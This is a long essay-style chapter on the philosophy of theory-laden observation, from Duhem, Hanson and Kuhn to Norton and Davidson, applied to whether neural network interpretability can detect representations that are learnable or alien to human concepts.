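# Theory-Laden Observation and the Search for Non-Human Concepts in Neural Networks

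## The thesis that observation depends on concepts

Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when its content, wording or selection depends on what the observer already believes or has concepts for. A doctor who examines a feverish patient with red spots may report the spots, symptoms of measles, or a case of measles, and the last report assumes a good deal of medical theory. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, Norwood Russell Hanson, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend wrote the best-known statements of the thesis that all scientific observation is theory-laden to some degree. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had proposed much of the idea some fifty years earlier.

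The thesis now bears on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots and image classifiers. Interpretability researchers often report that a network has formed a concept that people also have. If observers report what their own concepts equip them to report, these researchers may be finding humanlike concepts because they look for them. The opposing argument is that different learners exposed to the same world, or the same human text, form much the same concepts, so researchers should expect humanlike findings. Weighing the two requires knowing what the thesis claims, how good the evidence for it is, and which replies to it hold up.

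The thesis's original opponents were the logical empiricists, philosophers of the early and middle twentieth century who wanted observation to serve as neutral ground between theories. They thought of testing a theory as comparing sentences that state what an observer should report, derived from the theory, with sentences the observer does report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) recounts how Carl Hempel, a leading logical empiricist, wanted these reports to state facts that anyone present could confirm, such as that a pointer met a mark on a dial or a test substance changed colour. The logical empiricists also had a political reason for wanting neutral ground. Nazi ideologues claimed that Jews and Aryans thought in fundamentally different ways, and that Einstein's physics was therefore unfit for German students. The logical empiricists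 could answer by appealing to evidence open to everyone, but that answer needs further defence if observers' reports already contain theory.

### The original examples

The oldest example is Duhem's. A visitor walks into a physics laboratory and sees an electric cell, spools, silk-covered copper wire, small cups of mercury, and an iron bar that carries a mirror. As the bar oscillates, the mirror throws a band of light that moves back and forth along a scale. Asked what he is doing, the physicist says that he is measuring the electrical resistance of the spools, not that he is studying the oscillations of the bar. If the visitor asks how the resistance relates to the moving light, the physicist advises him to take a course in electricity. Both men see the same light, but only the physicist knows the theory needed to interpret its motion as a measurement of resistance.

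The example belongs to a larger argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, Duhem (1861–1916) is best known in philosophy for holding that experiments do not straightforwardly refute hypotheses. But Duhem (1954), in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, the English version of a 1906 book, allowed that comparing theory with fact follows very simple rules in sciences where mathematical theory has not yet introduced its symbols. For those sciences he was content to repeat the physiologist Claude Bernard's advice that experimenters should distrust fixed ideas and keep their minds free. His claim therefore concerned what a physicist's report means, and left open whether the physicist and the visitor see the same thing.

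In *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958, Hanson (1965) argued that, in one important sense, observers with different theories do not see the same thing when they look at the same object. He imagined Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe on a hill, watching the sun at dawn. Kepler held that the earth moves around a stationary sun, while Tycho held that the sun moves around a stationary earth. Hanson granted that the same light reaches both men, that their retinas react alike, and that any sketches they made would match, each showing a bright yellow-white disc between a patch of green and a patch of blue. It is natural to conclude from this that Kepler and Tycho see the same thing and interpret it differently.

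Hanson resisted that conclusion by arguing that interpreting is an activity and so takes time. Herodotus was at some point halfway through interpreting the wars between the Greeks and the Persians, but nobody is ever halfway through interpreting a line drawing of a cube as a box seen from below. The drawing can suddenly switch from looking like a box seen from below to looking like one seen from above, though nothing on the paper or the retina has changed. Hanson said the change is in the organisation of what one sees, and that this organisation is no more an extra item in the picture than a plot is an extra event in a story.

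Hanson added that seeing a thing involves knowing what it would do. Someone who sees an X-ray tube sees that it would smash if it fell on stone and that its target will get very hot. A child who has only learned the phrase "X-ray tube" sees neither. At dawn, Tycho sees that the sun is starting its daily circuit, while Kepler sees that the horizon is turning away from a star that does not move. On this account, theory is part of seeing from the start, and Hanson called such seeing "theory-laden".

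Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, a chapter defending a modest form of empiricism, objects that Hanson conflates two senses of "see": undergoing a visual stimulus and recognising what it is a stimulus of. Two people can look at a house that only one of them knows as his childhood home, and there is nothing mysterious about that. Norton is probably right about the word "see". But Hanson himself insisted that where two scientists see different things, there is always a prior sense in which they see the same thing, and his point about research still holds. Hanson's chapter opens with two microbiologists looking at a clot in a stained cell. One takes it for an artefact of poor staining, the other for a part of the cell, the Golgi body. Whatever "see" means, they will record different data and plan different experiments.

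In *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) drew on psychology and history. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman had briefly shown playing cards to people, including some impossible ones, such as a black four of hearts. People reported the ordinary counterpart, a red four of hearts. They began to say that something looked wrong only after repeated exposures, and later still they described the cards correctly. Kuhn stressed that once people had acquired the missing category, they identified the odd cards as soon as the exposure was long enough to identify any card. He suspected that perceiving anything definite first requires something like a paradigm, his word for the framework of theory and practice that a scientific community shares.

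Kuhn was more careful with this experiment than many who have cited it, and said that such experiments could only be suggestive. The experimenter holds the card and knows that it is black, and without this outside standard nobody could say that the subject's perception was wrong. Scientists have no such standard, so Kuhn turned to history for indirect evidence. His closest parallel to the card experiment was the discovery of Uranus. On at least seventeen occasions between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star where Uranus must have been. One of the best of them saw it on four successive nights in 1769 and did not notice that it moved. Twelve years later William Herschel, using a much better telescope that he had built himself, noticed that the object had a disc, which was odd for a star. He kept watching, found that it moved, and announced that it was a comet. After some months of failed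 attempts to fit a comet's orbit to it, the astronomer Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet.

The case does not isolate the effect of concepts, because Herschel succeeded partly through a better instrument as well as a readier mind. The four nights of 1769 are the best evidence, since the observer had the relevant positions in his own notes. Kuhn also noted that after Herschel's discovery, astronomers who were now prepared to find more planets identified twenty asteroids with ordinary telescopes in the first half of the nineteenth century. He admitted that the evidence linking these finds to Herschel's discovery was equivocal.

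### Four ways in which concepts enter

These examples show different ways that observation can depend on concepts, and much confusion in the later debate came from treating them as one. Concepts can affect what observers attend to, what they perceive, what the words in their reports mean, and what theory they assume when they use an instrument.

In the simplest case, observers' concepts affect what they attend to. Kuhn asked what an Aristotelian physicist and Galileo would each have measured when watching a stone swing on a string. The Aristotelian, who thought of the stone as falling with difficulty towards its natural place, would have measured its weight, the height to which it had been raised and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo, who thought of the swing as a constrained circular motion, measured the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Neither list contains an error. (This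 is a thought experiment, since no records of Aristotelian pendulum experiments exist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.) In a real case from 1978, the astronomer James Christy noticed a fuzzy region beside Pluto on some photographs. He went back to older pictures, many of which he had already examined closely to calculate Pluto's orbit, and now found in them the regular motion of a moon, Charon. *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, Brewer and Lambert's review of the psychological and historical evidence, compares this with an experiment in which people watched two superimposed films, followed only one and could recall little of the other.

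A stronger claim is that concepts affect perception itself, so that an observer can attend to the right place and still have the wrong experience. The card experiment is one example. Another is the case of N-rays, a supposed new form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. Detecting N-rays required fine visual judgements, such as whether a spark had become slightly more active. About a hundred scientists published some 300 papers on the properties of the rays. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and disturbed the apparatus so that no rays could have been present, but the observers kept reporting them.

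Theory can also affect what the words in an observation report mean. Two physicists may see the same thermometer reading and write down the same "temperature", while one thinks of heat as a fluid called caloric and the other thinks of it as the average energy of moving particles. Feyerabend took this idea furthest. He held that the meaning of an observation sentence comes from the theories connected with it, and concluded that rival theories may have no observation statements in common. In that case no experiment could decide between them, because there would be no agreed sentence in which to state its result.

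Observations made with an instrument depend on theories about how it works, whether or not the person using it is aware of them. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever only if claims about how such thermometers respond to body heat are true. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, which produces coloured maps of brain activity, depends on a much longer chain of claims. The scanner makes protons in the blood and tissue emit radio signals, which fade at different rates depending on how much oxygen the blood carries. Algorithms use these differences to estimate where the oxygen is, and researchers assume that a rich oxygen supply means neurons are firing nearby. A computer then colours in the map. Researchers can perceive a bright patch on the map perfectly well, since the doubtful steps all come before the picture. Kuhn (1962), in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*,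 another chapter of the same book, made the general point that anyone who chooses to use a particular apparatus in a particular way assumes that only certain kinds of circumstance will arise.

### Illusions, data and microscopes

The best-known objection to the thesis concerns perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor observed in 1984 that one line still looks longer even to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. If being certain that the lines are equal cannot change how they look, he reasoned, a belief about the solar system is unlikely to change how the dawn looks. He concluded that vision is a module, a mental system that works without access to the rest of what a person believes. He granted that the module might contain assumptions of its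 own, but these are the same in Kepler and in Tycho, so they cannot make scientists see things differently.

Paul Churchland opposed Jerry Fodor, in an exchange that ran to 1988, and defended a very strong form of theory-ladenness. Kuhn's book already contained some of the relevant evidence. People who put on goggles with inverting lenses at first see the world upside down and are badly disoriented, but after a while their visual field flips over and things look normal again. So perception is not fixed for life. This is weaker evidence for the thesis than it may seem, however, because the wearers knew from the first minute which way up the room was, and their perception changed through long practice.

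Brewer and Lambert agree with Fodor about the illusion but disagree with him about the general claim. They cite a 1935 experiment in which Robert Leeper showed people a clear picture of either an old woman or a young one, then an ambiguous drawing that can be seen as either. Almost everyone saw the figure they had been shown first. Recent exposure to a similar picture could explain this result, and such exposure is hardly a theory. But in 1961, B. R. Bugelski and Delia Alampay found a large shift with a drawing that can look like a rat or a man, after showing people pictures of other animals but no rat. In a 1981 study that comes closer to science, Richard Gunstone and Richard White dropped an iron ball and a plastic ball in front of first-year college students. Those who expected the heavier ball to fall faster were more likely to report that it had.

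In all these cases the stimulus was ambiguous or poor, or the judgement was hard, and Brewer and Lambert think that theory strongly shapes perception only under such conditions. No theory will make a needle that points to 10 on a clear dial look as if it points to 3. In 1572 Tycho saw a new star, although both Aristotelian doctrine and his own experience gave him reason to believe that there could be none. Their conclusion seems right. The perceptual form of the thesis is true within limits, and scientists can reduce its effects by building instruments that are easy to read, as they have mostly done.

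In another reply, James Bogen and James Woodward questioned the account of testing that the logical empiricists and their critics shared. They argued in 1988 that scientists test theories against phenomena, which are stable and repeatable features of the world, rather than against individual observations. Scientists infer these phenomena from data, which are the messy records of particular occasions. For example, lead's melting point of about 327.5 °C is a phenomenon, while a single thermometer reading is a piece of data that no theory of metals predicts. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, his data reflected the state of his galvanometers, the placing of his electrodes, the slow deterioration of the nerve and the heavy footsteps of his teacher A. V. Hill on the laboratory stairs, which no theory of the nerve impulse would predict.

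If this is how testing works, a distortion in one observer's perception is another source of error, like the footsteps, and researchers can often measure it. Astronomers did so in the nineteenth century. Observers worked out when a star crossed the meridian by noting the times at which it passed a series of lines in the telescope. The Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, had dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook for recording times consistently 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne's own. Friedrich Bessel later realised that careful observers differ from one another by a constant amount. Others measured the differences and corrected for them, then built a machine with an artificial star to compare each observer's timing with a known true time, and eventually replaced the eye with a photographic plate. Norton uses the episode to argue that checking need not stop at human perception, because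 researchers can also study the observer when an observation is in doubt.

Bogen and Woodward's account moves the problem as much as it solves it, since it gives concepts less influence on perception and more on the analysis of data. Someone still has to decide which features of the data reflect the phenomenon and which come from disturbances such as footsteps, and that decision draws on beliefs about what kind of phenomenon is there.

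Ian Hacking replied that we see with a microscope rather than through it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his 1981 position. Using one is more like using a tool than looking through a window. In 1983 he argued for trusting a structure when it appears in images from two microscopes that work on different physical principles. Both microscopes' theories may be wrong, but the two errors would have to produce the same spurious structure in the same place, and there is no reason why they should. In the case of Hanson's microbiologists, if a technique that uses no stain showed the same body in the cell, the charge that staining had created it would lose most of its force.

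The strength of this argument depends on how independent the instruments are, since two techniques that require the same sample preparation may share an artefact. Agreement between instruments is a reason to believe that something is there, but it does little to show that the observers have described it correctly, and it is no reason to believe that the instruments have shown everything.

### Depending on a theory, and depending on the theory under test

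Even if every observation depends on some theory, it does not follow that no observation can test a theory fairly, because the theory an observation depends on may be different from the one it tests. The more pessimistic versions of the thesis depend on the mistaken inference from the first claim to the second.

The chemist Joseph Priestley believed that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier came to believe that they combine with oxygen. Priestley taught Lavoisier a test in which one collects a gas over water, adds nitric oxide and notes how far the water rises. Priestley took the change in level to indicate how much phlogiston the gas contained, whereas Lavoisier, after he had given up phlogiston, took it to indicate free oxygen. Yet both men reported the same water levels. Their reports relied on many assumptions, including that graduated tubes were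 reliable, but the two men did not disagree about any of them.

Norton calls the general procedure "winding back". An observation is the outcome of a physical process with many stages, and one can describe it at any of them. When a description takes a contested theory for granted, one goes back to an earlier stage where the description needs neither that theory nor its rivals. His examples come from the history of relativity, which Feyerabend had used on the other side. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in flowing water. Light travels at speed *c* in a vacuum and at *c/n* in still water, where *n* is the refractive index of water. If the water flows at speed *v* in the same direction as the light, one might expect a total of *c/n* + *v*. Fizeau found instead

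*c/n* + *v*(1 − 1/*n*²),

so that the light gains only a fraction of the water's speed. Fizeau understood this through the theory of the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light: the moving water drags some of the ether along. Special relativity has no ether and gives the same value by a different route. Its rule for combining the two speeds is

(*c/n* + *v*) / (1 + *v*/(*nc*)),

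which for water moving much more slowly than light comes to almost exactly Fizeau's expression. The result was open to both parties because no quantity in it came from either theory. One gets *n* from the bending of light, *v* from the volume of water delivered in a given time, and the change in the speed of light from a shift in interference fringes. Einstein used the result in developing special relativity and saw no need to comment on its origins in ether theory.

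Winding back requires that someone has kept records of the earlier stages, and Norton concedes that this is not always so. Scientists also cannot always keep the theory under test out of the procedure, but a test that assumes a theory can still produce evidence against it. Robert Millikan designed his oil-drop experiment, which measured the charge of the electron, around the assumption that charge comes in equal units. Woodward has pointed out that this assumption did not guarantee the result, because the drops could have yielded charges with no common unit, which would have been evidence against it. The physicists who detect gravitational waves face a harder case, because they extract the signal with models based on general relativity, which they also want to test. Among other checks, they subtract the modelled signal from the data and examine whether the remainder looks like pure noise.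 If relativity were wrong in a way that mattered, the remainder should contain more than noise.

When judging a theory-laden observation, it is therefore useful to ask whether the procedure could have produced a different result if the theory under test were false. Millikan's procedure could have. But when a procedure sorts every input into one of two categories that the investigator chose in advance, the fact that every input fits is very weak evidence for those categories.

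### Wrong descriptions and omissions

An observer's concepts can lead them to describe something wrongly or to leave something out, and people would discover these two kinds of error in different ways.

A wrong description is still a claim that others can test. In the 1920s, assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory watched a screen for faint flashes and reported that silicon and certain other elements gave off particles under radioactive bombardment. Researchers in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory saw no such flashes. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson and had the assistants watch the screen while he switched, without telling them, between the normal arrangement and one in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Chadwick's test discredited the claim without his first having to persuade anyone to adopt a new theory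 of the atom.

When an observation leaves something out, critics have no claim to test. The gas test that gave Priestley and Lavoisier common ground also kept both of them from recognizing oxygen as a distinct gas. According to Kuhn, the standard procedure was to mix two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shake the mixture over water and measure what was left. Long experience had taught chemists that ordinary air leaves one volume and that any other gas leaves more. When Priestley and Lavoisier tested oxygen this way, they got a residue close to one volume, and each identified the gas as a form of ordinary air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost no residue. The original measurement was correct, but the standard procedure made no allowance for a gas that behaves as oxygen does, and reading the tube more carefully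 would not have revealed this.

X-rays have a similar history. By the 1890s many European laboratories were using cathode-ray tubes. Since Wilhelm Röntgen's tube produced X-rays in 1895, Kuhn infers that some of the others had been producing them for years. The unrecognised radiation may have affected results those laboratories published, but nothing in the publications indicated it. At least one other investigator had seen the glow that X-rays caused and had not recognised its significance.

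It matters whether an omitted observation can be recovered later, and some can because a record of them survives. In 1875 the physicist Arthur Worthington began studying how drops splash. He lit the falling drops with a flash and drew the image left in his eye, and his drawings showed splashes of perfect radial symmetry. When he turned to photography in 1894, the splashes came out irregular. He went back to his old drawings and discovered that he had drawn some lopsided splashes but set them aside as accidents. In his notebook for 16 April 1912, Millikan wrote "Publish" next to the data for an oil drop. Beside the value he later calculated from them he wrote "Won't work", and he neither published the drop nor explained its absence. Historians know about it because the notebook survives. The early sightings of Uranus also survived, recorded as positions of a supposed star, and one later search,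 cited by Brewer and Lambert, found twenty-two of them, compared with Kuhn's seventeen.

In each of these cases, nothing in the published result showed that anything was missing. Researchers found the omission because the raw material had been kept and they had a reason to return to it, usually a new concept or instrument. Where nobody took the measurement, as with the untried proportions of nitric oxide, only a new experiment can supply it. A body of correct observations is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing else to observe.

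### Neural networks as objects of observation

A neural network consists of many simple computing units, usually arranged in layers, and training on examples sets the strength of the connections between them. While the network processes an input, such as a sentence or an image, each unit takes on a number called its activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector. A representation is a pattern of activations that tracks some regularity in the inputs and that the network's later computation uses. A pattern that tracks a regularity but makes no difference to what the network does is therefore not a representation. A feature is a candidate unit of representation, often a direction in the space of activations. A label is the description in human language that a researcher or another model gives to a feature.

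Three tools recur in the chapters that follow. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns rather than receives from the researcher. In an intervention, a researcher changes activations and measures the effect on the network's output.

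Observing a network avoids several of the difficulties that troubled Katz and Chadwick. A researcher who has the network's files can read every activation exactly and get the same numbers by running the same input again. The raw record is complete for the inputs that someone has chosen to run, so an omission can in principle always be recovered. But a list of several million numbers is data in Bogen and Woodward's sense, and no one publishes it as a finding. To produce a finding, researchers group activations into features, select some features and inputs to study, and name what the features stand for. Their concepts influence each of these steps. A bad name is a faulty description that further tests can expose. If no researcher thinks to look for a distinction in the network, the results will omit it, as Priestley's omitted oxygen. When researchers report that a network has a humanlike concept,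 it therefore remains open how much of the report reflects the network, how much reflects the concepts they brought with them, and what else the network uses that their methods missed.

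## What would count as an alien representation

Someone who says that a neural network contains non-human concepts may mean that the network uses something nobody has named yet, or that it uses something nobody could ever understand. The first claim is modest, and a new word may be all that is needed. If the second were true of much that matters in a network, it would permanently limit interpretability. People can easily present evidence for the first claim as if it supported the second.

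### Familiar, learnable and alien

A representation is familiar if an existing human concept describes it adequately. It is learnable if no existing human concept does, but people can come to grasp it through explanation or practice. It is alien if the network uses it and people cannot grasp it even with explanation, practice and tools. A reasonable test of grasp is whether people, once taught, can predict when the representation will be active on new inputs.

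A representation can be familiar even if no single word stands for it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for studying representations that have no human counterpart, gives this example: Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while English speakers can call both "blue". An English-speaking researcher who found a feature that responded only to lighter blue would need two words for it, but would understand it at once. People can also understand new combinations of familiar parts, as anyone who knows what a human and a fish are can understand a mermaid.

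A representation can have an unfamiliar format and still encode a familiar human concept. For example, Pierucci and colleagues cite a finding that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle in activation space and use the circle for calculations that wrap around from the end of the week to the beginning.

If a researcher cannot see what the inputs that most strongly activate a feature have in common, there are four possible explanations. The inputs may have nothing in common, because the method produced a feature that the network never uses. They may share something that a specialist would recognise immediately, as a chemist would recognise that the molecules in a list all come in mirror-image forms. They may share something that nobody has a concept for but that people could learn, or the feature may be alien.

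Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of accepting a label that fits only roughly. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a piece of music that seems about to close but doesn't, a legal exception that changes how a rule reads, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. The label "violated expectation" fits all four fairly well, but the network might be using a more specific distinction. If so, a researcher who stopped at that label would wrongly classify a learnable or alien representation as familiar.

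People also call concepts alien when they are only hard to learn. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares a system that reasons with exotic physics to a modern physicist who turns up in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and has to explain how they work. The physicist would have a very hard time, yet students now learn the relevant theory in a few years, so the physicist's concepts are learnable by the definitions used here. The difficulty still matters in practice, because a concept that takes years to teach is little help to someone who must decide this month whether to release a network.

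According to the same essay, more capable systems will probably keep roughly human concepts for things like dogs and tables, but depart from them in mathematics, fundamental physics and special-purpose activities. One reason it gives is that people have replaced their concepts in physics many times since the ancient Greeks but have hardly changed their concept of a dog. This pattern is a sensible guide to where new concepts may appear, but it can't show whether any of them would be alien, because the history of science contains only concepts that some human has grasped.

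### Two formal versions

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, reproduce a picture from Kim's earlier work that shows machine concepts and human concepts as two overlapping sets, each containing some concepts the other lacks. They treat understanding a network as a communication problem and propose inventing words for the machine concepts that people lack. New words would help with learnable representations but not with alien ones, since a word is useful only to people who can learn what it means.

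Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a further division. They write *C*ₘ for the concepts a machine can understand and *C*ₕ for those its human interpreter can understand. The set *C*ₘ \ *C*ₕ contains the concepts that the machine can understand but the interpreter can't. Some of these may become understandable to the interpreter with effort, translation or a good explanation. They use the term alien concepts for a smaller set within it, *C*ₐ, whose members play a causal role in the network's computation and are "effectively untranslatable" into human terms.

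Pierucci and colleagues use one division where Ayonrinde and Jaburi use two. The set *M* contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. *H* is the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them, and *X* = *M* \ *H* is the rest, whose members they call xeno-representations. The scheme leaves out human concepts that the model lacks.

These definitions can classify the same representation differently as people learn. Suppose a network trained on measurements of gases in 1770 had come to represent the difference between oxygen and ordinary air. No chemist then had an adequate concept of oxygen, so the representation would belong to *X*. Twenty years later chemists did have one, so the same representation would belong to *H*, although the network had not changed. On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definitions, it would likewise have left *C*ₘ \ *C*ₕ.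 But it would never have been in *C*ₐ, because chemists proved able to learn it. Learning can correct a mistaken belief about which concepts people are able to grasp, but it does not make an alien concept learnable.

A report that a representation lies in *X* therefore needs a date, since one new word may be enough to overturn it. People also revise the concepts they already have. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how concepts arise from experience, stresses that concepts split, merge and acquire new names as explanations improve. After such a change, a representation that people once thought they had described can fall only partly within *H*.

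The word "effectively" in the definition of *C*ₐ leaves open how much time and which tools people may use. If only today's tools count, *C*ₐ will shrink as the tools improve. Its boundary is fixed only on a strict reading that covers every explanation and tool people could ever have, and nobody can try all of those.

Pierucci and colleagues also move between the two kinds of claim. Their introduction considers concepts that humans are incapable of representing, which would be alien. Their formal definition requires only that no adequate human concept be available, so it also covers representations that people could learn. One of their invented examples, the "Echoid", makes it more likely that words far apart in a text will share some feature of spelling. They say that people could describe it completely, so it is a familiar representation of an arbitrary pattern. At the other extreme, they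 imagine a "xenofold", a structure spread over so many layers that no single measurement shows how it is organised. Finding an Echoid in a real network would not be evidence that xenofolds exist.

### The conjecture that people can understand what matters

If *C*ₐ is large and important, interpretability cannot succeed by its own standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field therefore rests on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided the intelligence falls within some "explanatory complexity class" and contains implicit explanatory knowledge. Such knowledge is learned structure that accounts for a network's answers, rather than memorised answers. People may take as much time as they need and use concise explanations, memory devices and other aids. The weak form is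 that they can understand most of the important behaviour under the same conditions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they do not argue that either form is true, and they invite others to prove or refute them. They also leave the definition of an explanatory complexity class to later work. Without that definition, the strong principle is hard to test, because a defender could always assign an apparent counterexample to a higher class.

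Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest by analogy that, just as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other given enough time and memory, some intelligences may be able to explain any other intelligence of the same class. The analogy is weakest in the step from simulation to explanation, which the principle depends on. A person with a pencil could in principle simulate a network exactly by working through every multiplication, without understanding what any of it was for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would presumably agree, since they distinguish explanations from compressions such as a zip file.

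The weak principle is easier to believe but less reassuring. One measure of "most" that they suggest is the share of variation that an explanation accounts for. If people understood the features behind 99 per cent of the variation in a network's behaviour, the weak principle would hold, but the remaining 1 per cent might include the rare decisions that a safety researcher cares about most.

Both forms of the principle apply only to alien representations. A network full of learnable representations would not be a counterexample, and each one that people went on to learn would support the principle.

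### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues suspect that current methods mainly find what researchers already have names for. They use an argument about numbers to support the idea that there may be much more to find.

If a site in a network has eight units, each either on or off, it has 2⁸ = 256 possible states. The argument counts any set of these states as a property, and a state has the property if and only if it is in the set. Each state can be in or out of a set, so there are 2²⁵⁶ properties, or about 10⁷⁷.

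Now count the descriptions. There are two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, and the number of strings up to 100 bits long, including the empty one, is 2¹⁰¹ − 1, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Even if every string described a different property, the share of properties with a description that short would be less than

2¹⁰¹ / 2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹⁵⁵,

which is less than one in 10⁴⁶. A hundred bits is only a dozen or so characters of ordinary text, but doubling the allowance changes little. With 200 bits, the share is still less than one in 10¹⁶.

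Every property at this site has a description, because 256 bits are enough to list a yes or no for each state, but almost none has a short one. The argument becomes stronger if we idealise activations as continuous, so that a site has infinitely many states. We can then put all finite descriptions in a numbered list, assign a different state to each, and define a new property that includes each assigned state exactly when the corresponding description excludes it. This property differs from every property described on the list, so it has no finite description. But real networks store numbers to a limited precision, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that in those networks the gap is one of length and complexity.

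The arithmetic is correct, but we can learn almost nothing about trained networks from it, because training doesn't pick properties at random with an equal chance for each. A panel of eight light switches also has 256 states and 2²⁵⁶ properties, but its owner cares about perhaps a dozen of them, such as whether the hall light is on. Training keeps what reduces the network's errors, and later parts of the network can use a property only if they can detect it. A typical later unit might multiply each of the eight activations by a weight, add the results and switch on if the total passes a threshold. At ten bits each, the eight weights and the threshold take 90 bits to specify, so every property that such a unit can detect belongs to the tiny minority with short descriptions.

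Pierucci and colleagues concede that most of the possible properties may be arbitrary divisions of activation space, or noise, and that only an empirical study can show whether a trained network uses any that lie beyond human concepts. They apply the same reasoning to the idea that a network could occupy a state halfway between its representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. That midpoint exists in activation space, but it is of interest only if the network does something systematic with it.

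The length of a description is also a poor measure of whether people can understand it. The 90 bits above spell out a rule about weights that may mean nothing to the reader. The states in which a network represents Paris might take pages to list as activations, though one English word picks them out. A description's length depends on the language, which people can change. If a network used a thousand unnamed distinctions, researchers could give each its own ten-bit name. The count limits how many properties can have short names at the same time, but it doesn't determine which ones do or whether people could understand the new names.

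### Davidson's argument against untranslatable concepts

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt that anyone could recognise an alien concept. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973) attacked the view that different peoples or periods organise experience through different sets of concepts, so that what is true within one set may have no equivalent in another. Kuhn and Feyerabend were among his targets.

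Davidson began by tying concepts to language. In his argument, as described in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, each conceptual scheme corresponds to a set of languages that people can translate into one another. Two schemes therefore differ only if people cannot translate between the languages that express them.

Davidson then considered a language that nobody could translate at all. People normally come to treat strange sounds as speech by working out what some of them mean. If speakers make a certain sound whenever it starts to rain, for example, that sound may well be about rain. If every attempt to interpret the sounds failed, there would be little reason to regard them as speech, let alone as expressing a foreign set of concepts.

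Partial failure of translation is the more realistic case. A translator cannot observe what speakers mean or believe, and has to infer both from what they say and when they say it. To get started, the translator must assume that the speakers are mostly right about ordinary things. When a sentence later makes no sense, the translator can always conclude either that the speakers have an odd belief or that some word has been mistranslated. The translator never has to conclude that their concepts are radically different, and Davidson held that nobody could be in a position to do so.

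Davidson also argued that rival schemes would need some neutral content to organise, and that nobody can make sense of content free of all interpretation. Hanson had made a similar objection to the idea that Kepler and Tycho first see the same thing and then interpret it. But Davidson's conclusion counts against the view that observers with different theories live in different worlds.

Davidson's reasoning poses a dilemma for anyone who reports an alien concept in a network. If the researcher can say what the concept is, people can grasp it, so it is not alien. If the researcher cannot, it is unclear why anyone should regard it as a concept rather than noise.

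Even if Davidson's argument is sound, it does not show that networks are free of influences that people cannot understand. The argument concerns what people could recognise as a concept, and a pattern of activations can affect what a network does whether or not anyone recognises it as one.

### Locating a representation without knowing what it means

The best reply to the dilemma is that researchers can find a representation in a network, and show that it matters, before they can say what it means. Davidson's translator has only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings to go on, but an interpretability researcher can also read and change the network's internal states. Pierucci and colleagues base a search procedure on this difference, and they distinguish experimental identification from semantic interpretation. Researchers have identified a representation when they can specify where it is,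 reproduce its pattern of activation, and intervene on it with stable effects. They can then refer to it by a number or a set of coordinates. Interpreting it means saying what distinction it encodes.

Studies of sperm whales are a partial precedent. Biologists have found that the whales' calls combine elements such as rhythm, tempo and ornamentation in ways that depend on context. They do not yet know what much of this communication does, but they have good reason to think the patterns are not noise, even without a translation. Similarly, if suppressing an unnamed feature in a chess program made it play worse in a thousand new positions, while suppressing randomly chosen features of the same size did not, the feature would clearly be doing something, even if we did not know what it meant.

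This answers the objection that an uninterpreted pattern might as well be noise, but it does not yet show that the pattern represents anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property *Z*. The activations must carry information about *Z*, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent *Z*. To test the third condition, a researcher transplants activations from an input that has *Z* into the processing of one that lacks it, and checks whether the network treats the second input as if it had *Z*.

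All three conditions refer to *Z*, and the researcher in this case cannot say what *Z* is. If *Z* is defined as whatever activates the feature, the third condition fails, because the feature can never misrepresent *Z*. The experiments would then show that the feature affects the network's behaviour, but not that it represents anything.

Sometimes the network's task supplies an independent standard for judging whether a feature has misfired. If the unnamed chess feature makes the program more confident of winning, researchers can compare its activity with the results of games. When it is active in positions that turn out badly, they have some reason to say it has misfired. Such errors would support the view that the feature stands for something about the position, even though no one could yet say what. The evidence would be indirect, because many other things can influence the results of games.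 A comparable standard is much harder to find for a language model feature that affects word choice in a wide range of texts.

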